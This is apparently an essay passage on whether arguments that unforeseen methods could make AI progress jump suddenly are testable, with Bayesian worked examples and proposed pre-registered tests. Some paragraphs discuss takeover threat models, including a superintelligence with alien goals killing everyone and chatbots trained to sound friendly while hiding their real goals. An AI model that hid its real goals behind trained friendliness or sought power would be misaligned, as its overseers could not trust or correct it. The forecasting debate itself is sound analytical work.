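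A jump in all the tests at once would still show up in an index that combines them. If Cunningham and colleagues are right that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points, an unforeseen method that suddenly made AI software a hundred times more efficient would add about 30 points, or two years of progress at the current rate. The index has shown no jump that large. A sudden 2.7x gain would add about 6 points, or five months of progress, and someone could mistake it for an unusually good model. AlphaEvolve's 1% saving on training would add about a day and a half of progress. The index could still miss a jump in an ability that its tests don't cover, such as choosing which research problems to work on.

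These conversions also show why AI Impacts' survey is a poor guide to how sudden AI progress could be. At 15 points a year, a century of progress would be 1,500 points, or more than 330 doublings of efficiency. No unforeseen method could supply a gain that large, which is a factor with a hundred digits. The faster a field already moves, the larger a jump must be to count as many years of progress, so a field like AI could have enormously important jumps that all fall short of the survey's threshold. A hundredfold gain overnight would count as only two years of progress, but it would still leave developers two years less to prepare for what came next.

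## Whether the argument can be tested

Someone who expects an unforeseen method to make AI a hundred times more capable overnight, but gives no date, can hold that view for decades without being proved wrong. Critics of the argument from magic therefore call it unfalsifiable. The term comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation could refute it.

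Critics who call the argument untestable mean different things. Some mean that no observation could contradict it. Others mean that it may rule out something in the distant future but predicts nothing about the AI systems people can study now. Still others object to how people use it in debate, because whenever a sceptic names an obstacle, a proponent can answer that a smarter mind would find a way round it.

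### Claims that no observation could refute

Finding a much better way of building AI would prove that such methods exist, but a failure to find one proves little unless somebody shows that no such method is possible. Similarly, seeing only white swans doesn't refute the claim that a black one exists somewhere.

MIRI's first blog post, in 2007, implied that an AI could earn money, charm people and prove the Riemann hypothesis. These claims about what an AI could do have held up well, but nothing could have refuted them. If every chatbot in 2025 had been charmless, a later AI could still have been charming.

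Yudkowsky's 2008 passage claimed only a significant probability of surprise, which no single outcome can contradict. But a vague claim can still fit the evidence worse than a more precise one. Suppose a forecaster expects half of all forecasts based on known mechanisms to be too low. A defender of magic gives no figure and treats every possible number of low forecasts out of ten, from 0 to 10, as equally likely, so she gives each result a chance of about 9%. If exactly five are too low, a result her rival gave a 25% chance, the evidence favours him by about 2.7 to 1. It favours her only if at least eight or at most two are too low.

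Claims about rare events are slower to test. Suppose the defender thinks each year has a 15% chance of a large unforeseen gain, while her rival thinks 2%. One year without such a gain favours the rival by only about 1.15 to 1, but ten in a row favour him by about 4 to 1. A single large unforeseen gain would favour her by 7.5 to 1. So quiet years count against her, as long as she says when to start counting. If she says the chance applies only once AI systems are smarter than people, earlier years are not evidence either way.

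### Predictions about present systems

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that the case Yudkowsky and Soares make in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* can't be tested. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all valuable work. They accept that it would be unreasonable to demand an existing hostile superintelligence as evidence, but they think a prediction about superintelligence is credible only if it follows from a theory with evidence behind it. They call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes no testable predictions about earlier systems.

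Barnett and colleagues mainly dispute the claim that AI systems will have alien goals and kill everyone. They complain that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee today's language models or expect them to be so easy to make friendly, then maintained that their theory had always fitted the evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence of its real goals, because developers train it to say friendly things. Barnett and colleagues reply that the same reasoning would justify suspecting a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office of planning to poison everyone, which is logically possible but which there is no reason to believe without specific evidence. Much of their essay is about whether training an AI resembles evolution and whether bad behaviour by chatbots looks human or alien, which has no bearing on how fast AI will improve.

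The demand for predictions about earlier systems also applies to this argument, because it applies to any theory about later systems. Barnett had already made this demand of MIRI in 2024, arguing that a theory good enough to support sweeping and confident claims about the end should also support new predictions about the years before it.

The essay's doubts about a sharp line between "before" and "after" also apply here. Yudkowsky and Soares write that people can test their ideas only before AI becomes able to kill everyone, and that the ideas must then work the first time. Barnett and colleagues ask why there should be such a gap. If people bred or engineered smarter humans over many generations, they would see many intermediate stages and could correct problems as they appeared. Microsoft already has an intermediate level of power, since nobody could easily shut it down but it couldn't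 take over the world. Barnett and colleagues expect AI systems to pass through the same range.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a slow rise wouldn't help, because dragons that grow up slowly can still roast their owners. Their reply concerns safety, but the intermediate stages of AI progress also matter for judging the argument from magic. People could use those stages to check whether surprises become more common as AI systems improve, but if AI skips them, nobody will be able to collect that evidence in time to use it.

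Some readers distrusted *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* because of who wrote it. In the comments on a repost, one said it was hard to read in good faith when its writers' business is to speed up AI. Another replied that MIRI also pays its staff, and would struggle to raise money if it stopped warning of extinction. Barnett answered that he had formed his views before he had any plan to start an AI company, and had stated them publicly since at least 2023. The motives on either side don't affect what the argument predicts.

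Hanson had made a similar demand much earlier, when he told people to check their abstractions on familiar cases first. MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Test Near, Apply Far* dates his post to 3 December 2008, eight days after the magic passage. Companies had asked Hanson whether prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, could forecast topics far in the future. He said they could, but that doubters should test them on nearer questions. In *Vet Abstractions*, he says his main criticism of AI risk discussions is that they use untested abstractions. He suggests collecting examples, checking which abstract claims hold in them, and looking for patterns that the abstractions should fit.

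Yudkowsky asked how this rule would have worked before humans existed, when nobody could have tested any abstraction about human intelligence. Hanson conceded that an observer at that time might not have had enough evidence to anticipate us. His rule can therefore fail for the kind of change Yudkowsky has in mind. But the example doesn't show which untested idea the observer should have trusted instead. *[SEQ RERUN] Underconstrained Abstractions*, a summary of another of Yudkowsky's posts from the debate, concludes that people then need another way to decide which abstractions are useful.

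In *New report*, the post that announced his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky tries to connect his wider theory to existing data on the growth of our ancestors' brains. He reads this growth as evidence that extra brain tissue was becoming more valuable for survival and reproduction, presumably because evolution had produced better ways to wire it. Large brains use a lot of energy, so they should spread only if their benefits outweigh that drawback. If our ancestors' brains had stopped growing early, that would have counted against his reading. But better food could also have made it easier to supply large brains with energy, so the data fit more than one explanation. They also don't show how many good methods of building AI remain undiscovered.

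The charge that the argument predicts nothing about present systems is only partly right. If better search finds unforeseen methods, strong programs should already find things that specialists missed, and they do in Go, chess and mathematics. But people who expect gradual progress can accept this too. The two sides disagree about how large and how sudden the gains will be, and the 2008 passage predicts neither for systems weaker than people.

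### Theories that agree until late

Some people who share MIRI's worries reply that no theory is unfalsifiable by itself, because evidence counts against one theory by favouring another. If two theories predict the same observations, neither can be tested against the other, so the complaint of unfalsifiability applies equally to both.

Some people expect AI to make sudden gains once it passes some level of intelligence, and others expect progress to stay gradual. If both expect the same steady progress before that point, no measurement taken before then can favour either view. Anyone who objects that the sudden-gains view can't be tested yet would have to admit the same about the gradual view.

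Someone who expects gains to surge once AI systems outperform people at research can predict the same steady progress until then as someone who expects no surge. Defenders add that MIRI did risk being wrong in its disagreements with other opponents. People who thought human-level AI was generations away made different predictions from MIRI's, and many of them have since changed their minds.

Critics answer that someone with good grounds for predicting an asteroid impact can also say where the asteroid will appear in the sky next month, and that a forecast of the climate in 2100 implies something about 2040. Defenders reply that the end of a process is sometimes easier to predict than the middle. Nobody can say when an atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is less than one in a billion billion.

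Barnett accepts that this sometimes happens, but says he has seen no comparable reason to be confident about where AI will end up. That seems right to me, at least for the atom. Physicists can be sure about the hour because they have measured the half-life by observing many atoms, but nobody has observed an AI takeoff.

The gradual view is also easier to refute. A single large, sudden gain would rule it out, but a single year without one can't refute the expectation that one will come. By Popper's standard of falsifiability, this favours the gradual view.

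Popper's swans don't justify putting the whole burden of proof on either side, though people sometimes use them that way. A sceptic may treat superintelligence by 2100 like the black swan, and say that everyone should assume nobody can build one until someone does. An enthusiast may argue that if superintelligence were out of reach, there would have to be a reason, such as a proof that finding a design would take a blind search through an impossibly large number of candidates, and that everyone should assume it is within reach until someone produces that proof.

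The sceptic's version of the test is especially unfair for unforeseen methods, because it requires an example in advance, and anyone who could describe such a method would have foreseen it.

Two theories can be equally hard to test without being equally likely. Most past technologies improved mainly through small steps, so the gradual view starts out more likely. A forecaster who gives a sudden surge a 10% chance, and has since seen no evidence favouring either view, should stay at 10% and has no grounds for calling the idea refuted.

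### Answering every obstacle

A reader of the 2008 post objected that people are bad at predicting which seemingly impossible feats will come true, so the fact that some do is "neither here nor there". He added that crackpots everywhere use that fact to defend their own claims. Sidney Harris makes a similar joke in a cartoon where a scientist fills a gap in his calculation with a note that a miracle occurs, and a colleague suggests that he be more explicit at that step.

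Yudkowsky has a better reason for leaving out a step than the scientist in the cartoon, because Vinge's principle explains why nobody can write out every step a smarter mind would take. But that explanation isn't evidence that anyone can take the missing step, since it would apply equally well if there were no way around the obstacle.

Each time a proponent of explosive growth replies that a smarter system would probably get round an obstacle, the forecast depends on one more uncertain step. Suppose the forecast requires the system to get round ten obstacles, and it has a 50% chance with each. If the obstacles are independent, the chance that it gets round all ten is about one in a thousand. At 90% each, the chance is still only about 35%, so the forecast can be improbable even when the system is likely to get round each obstacle.

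He can fairly say that the obstacles aren't independent, since a system clever enough to get round nine of them will probably manage the tenth, or that it needs to get round only enough of them to keep growth going. Both replies are reasonable. Unlike a general appeal to intelligence, they are claims about particular obstacles, so critics can examine them.

### How much an observation should count

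One can ask how much more likely an observation is if the argument is right than if it is wrong, instead of asking whether the argument is falsifiable. Suppose a defender expects forecasts based on known mechanisms to be too low 80% of the time, while her rival expects 50%. Each forecast that is too low is then 1.6 times as likely on her view as on his, and each forecast that isn't is 0.4 times as likely. Multiplying these ratios together for ten forecasts gives the following results.

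| Forecasts out of ten that came out too low | What the evidence favours |
|---|---|
| 10 | The argument, by 110 to 1 |
| 9 | The argument, by 27 to 1 |
| 8 | The argument, by 6.9 to 1 |
| 7 | The argument, by 1.7 to 1 |
| 6 | The rival, by 2.3 to 1 |
| 5 | The rival, by 9.3 to 1 |

Seven low misses out of ten favour the argument only slightly, because 70% is close to halfway between the two predictions. Five out of ten is what her rival expected, and counts heavily against her. Someone who first gave her view a 20% chance should move to 30% after seven low misses, but to under 3% after five. Someone who started at 80% should fall to 30% after five.

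More forecasts would make it easier to tell which view is right. If 70 out of 100 forecasts turned out too low, that would favour the argument by more than 200 to 1, assuming the forecasts are independent. If they all depend on how good one new model turns out to be, they are closer to a single forecast.

If a jump in AI progress would strengthen someone's belief that progress comes in large jumps, a year without one must weaken it. Suppose she gives that view a 40% chance and thinks there is a 25% chance of seeing a jump next year. If a jump would raise her to 55%, a year without one must lower her to 35%, because the average of the two, weighted by the chance of each outcome, must equal her present 40%. Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence of large jumps, so he should count years of smooth progress as evidence against them, though perhaps only slight evidence.

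### Tests people could register in advance

Defenders and critics could agree on what to measure before anyone knows the results. If the argument is right, each of the four measures proposed below should change as AI systems take over more research and get better at it.

| What to record | If the argument is right | If progress keeps its past character |
|---|---|---|
| Share of mechanism-based forecasts that come out too low | Rises as the systems improve | Stays about the same |
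| Share of gains that come from methods experts had not listed | Rises | Stays near its past level |
| Share of working methods that experts had rated as poor | Rises | Stays about the same |
| Share of progress that comes from the largest gains | Rises | Stays the same, or falls as researchers try more ideas |

A panel could measure the first by forecasting the same kinds of quantity every year, using only the improvements its members can name. It should forecast obstacles, such as delays to new data centres, as well as test scores, because it might underestimate test scores for reasons that have little to do with unforeseen methods.

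The panel would also need many questions each year. If 50% of its forecasts came out low one year and 70% the next, a difference that large would appear by chance about one time in five with twenty forecasts a year, but less than one time in a hundred with a hundred a year. The forecasts people have checked so far are too few and too varied to show any trend. Experts' forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro were far too low, while *AI 2027* predicted faster progress for the following year than occurred.

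Measuring the share of gains from unlisted methods would require experts to deposit a sealed list of methods at the start of each year. Suppose software efficiency then triples, and the listed methods account for a doubling. Unlisted methods supplied the remaining 1.5-fold gain, about 37% of the total when counted in doublings. The list has to be specific, because an entry such as "a better training algorithm" would cover almost anything. A reasonable rule would be to count an entry only if an engineer could start work from it.

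Nobody seems to have tested the argument this way. Researchers have divided past gains by source only in retrospect, and their estimates of the Transformer's share range from about a ninth to nearly three-quarters. Because people invented the Transformer, the argument holds only if AI systems do better than people have, and nobody knows that baseline well. AI companies also keep many of their training methods secret, so an outside auditor would probably need their cooperation.

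Expert ratings would test the claim that people can't recognise some good solutions. Suppose an AI system proposes a thousand changes to a training method. Experts approve 100 of them, and 30 of those work. Someone then tries the 900 rejected changes, and 27 work. The experts recognised 30 of the 57 good ideas, or 53%. If that share fell to 20% with the next system, and then to 5%, it would be strong evidence that AI was increasingly finding good solutions that people can't recognise.

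The main expense is testing ideas that look bad. A laboratory could try a random tenth of the rejected proposals, but in this example it would find only about three that work, so its estimate would be rough. No one appears to have collected such ratings for AI research. Move 37 is the closest case, since professionals doubted it before they saw the result. In the primitive-sets problem, experts had overlooked the method, but nobody had asked them to rate it.

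To measure whether the tail of gains is getting heavier, researchers would need a record of the size of every improvement a laboratory adopts. The largest gain a system finds will grow as it tries more ideas, even if the tail hasn't changed. A fair comparison would therefore use the same number of improvements from each generation of systems, such as the first hundred.

This test would probably be the slowest. If one gain in a thousand supplies half of all progress, most samples of a hundred will miss it and make progress look smooth. The existing evidence comes from human research, and the surveys by Sherry and Thompson and by Grace both chose their cases in ways that could distort the results. AlphaEvolve's savings for Google were around 1%, but a few published successes can't show how the sizes of all its discoveries are distributed.

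A defender can explain a flat result on any of these tests by saying that today's systems aren't yet smart enough, and she could be right. If the effect grows with ability, some of it should show up before AI systems surpass people at research in general, especially in narrow tasks where they already surpass people. If it appears only beyond a threshold, as Yudkowsky and Soares suspect, every test could come out flat until shortly before a takeoff. The tests can count against the argument only if the defender says beforehand how capable a system must be for a flat result to lower her confidence.

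### Using the argument fairly

The argument can justify wider forecast ranges. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI will speed up research about 4-fold, with an 80% chance that the speed-up will be between 2x and 8x. If only half of her past 80% ranges contained the result, they were too narrow. Assuming her errors follow a bell curve when measured in doublings, she should make the range about 1.9 times as wide on that scale, or roughly 1.1x to 15x. Her middle estimate stays at 4x unless she has evidence that surprises tend to be upward.

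The argument can't overturn a known limit by itself. Another reader of the 2008 post thought forecasters in 1900 would have got some limits right, and quoted the physicist Arthur Eddington. Eddington wrote that if a new theory conflicts with Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism, the equations may be wrong, and if it conflicts with an experiment, the experimenters may have made a mistake. But he saw no hope for a theory that breaks the second law of thermodynamics.

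The strength of the argument that "a smarter mind would find a way" depends on the obstacle. It has some force against an estimate that a training run must take three months, because that estimate rests on current engineering, but none against the proof that sorting by comparison takes a minimum number of comparisons. A smarter mind might still sort without comparing, as radix sort does. Anyone who expects a way around a proven limit should say which of the proof's assumptions will fail.

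The argument also can't replace evidence that there is room for improvement. A system can make AI software a hundred times more efficient only if such a gain is possible and the system finds it. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that the gain is possible, and a 50% chance that a smarter system would find it if it is. She should then give a 15% chance that the system will achieve it. If the argument persuades her that the system would certainly find any possible gain, her estimate rises to 30%, and it can go no higher until she learns something new about algorithms.
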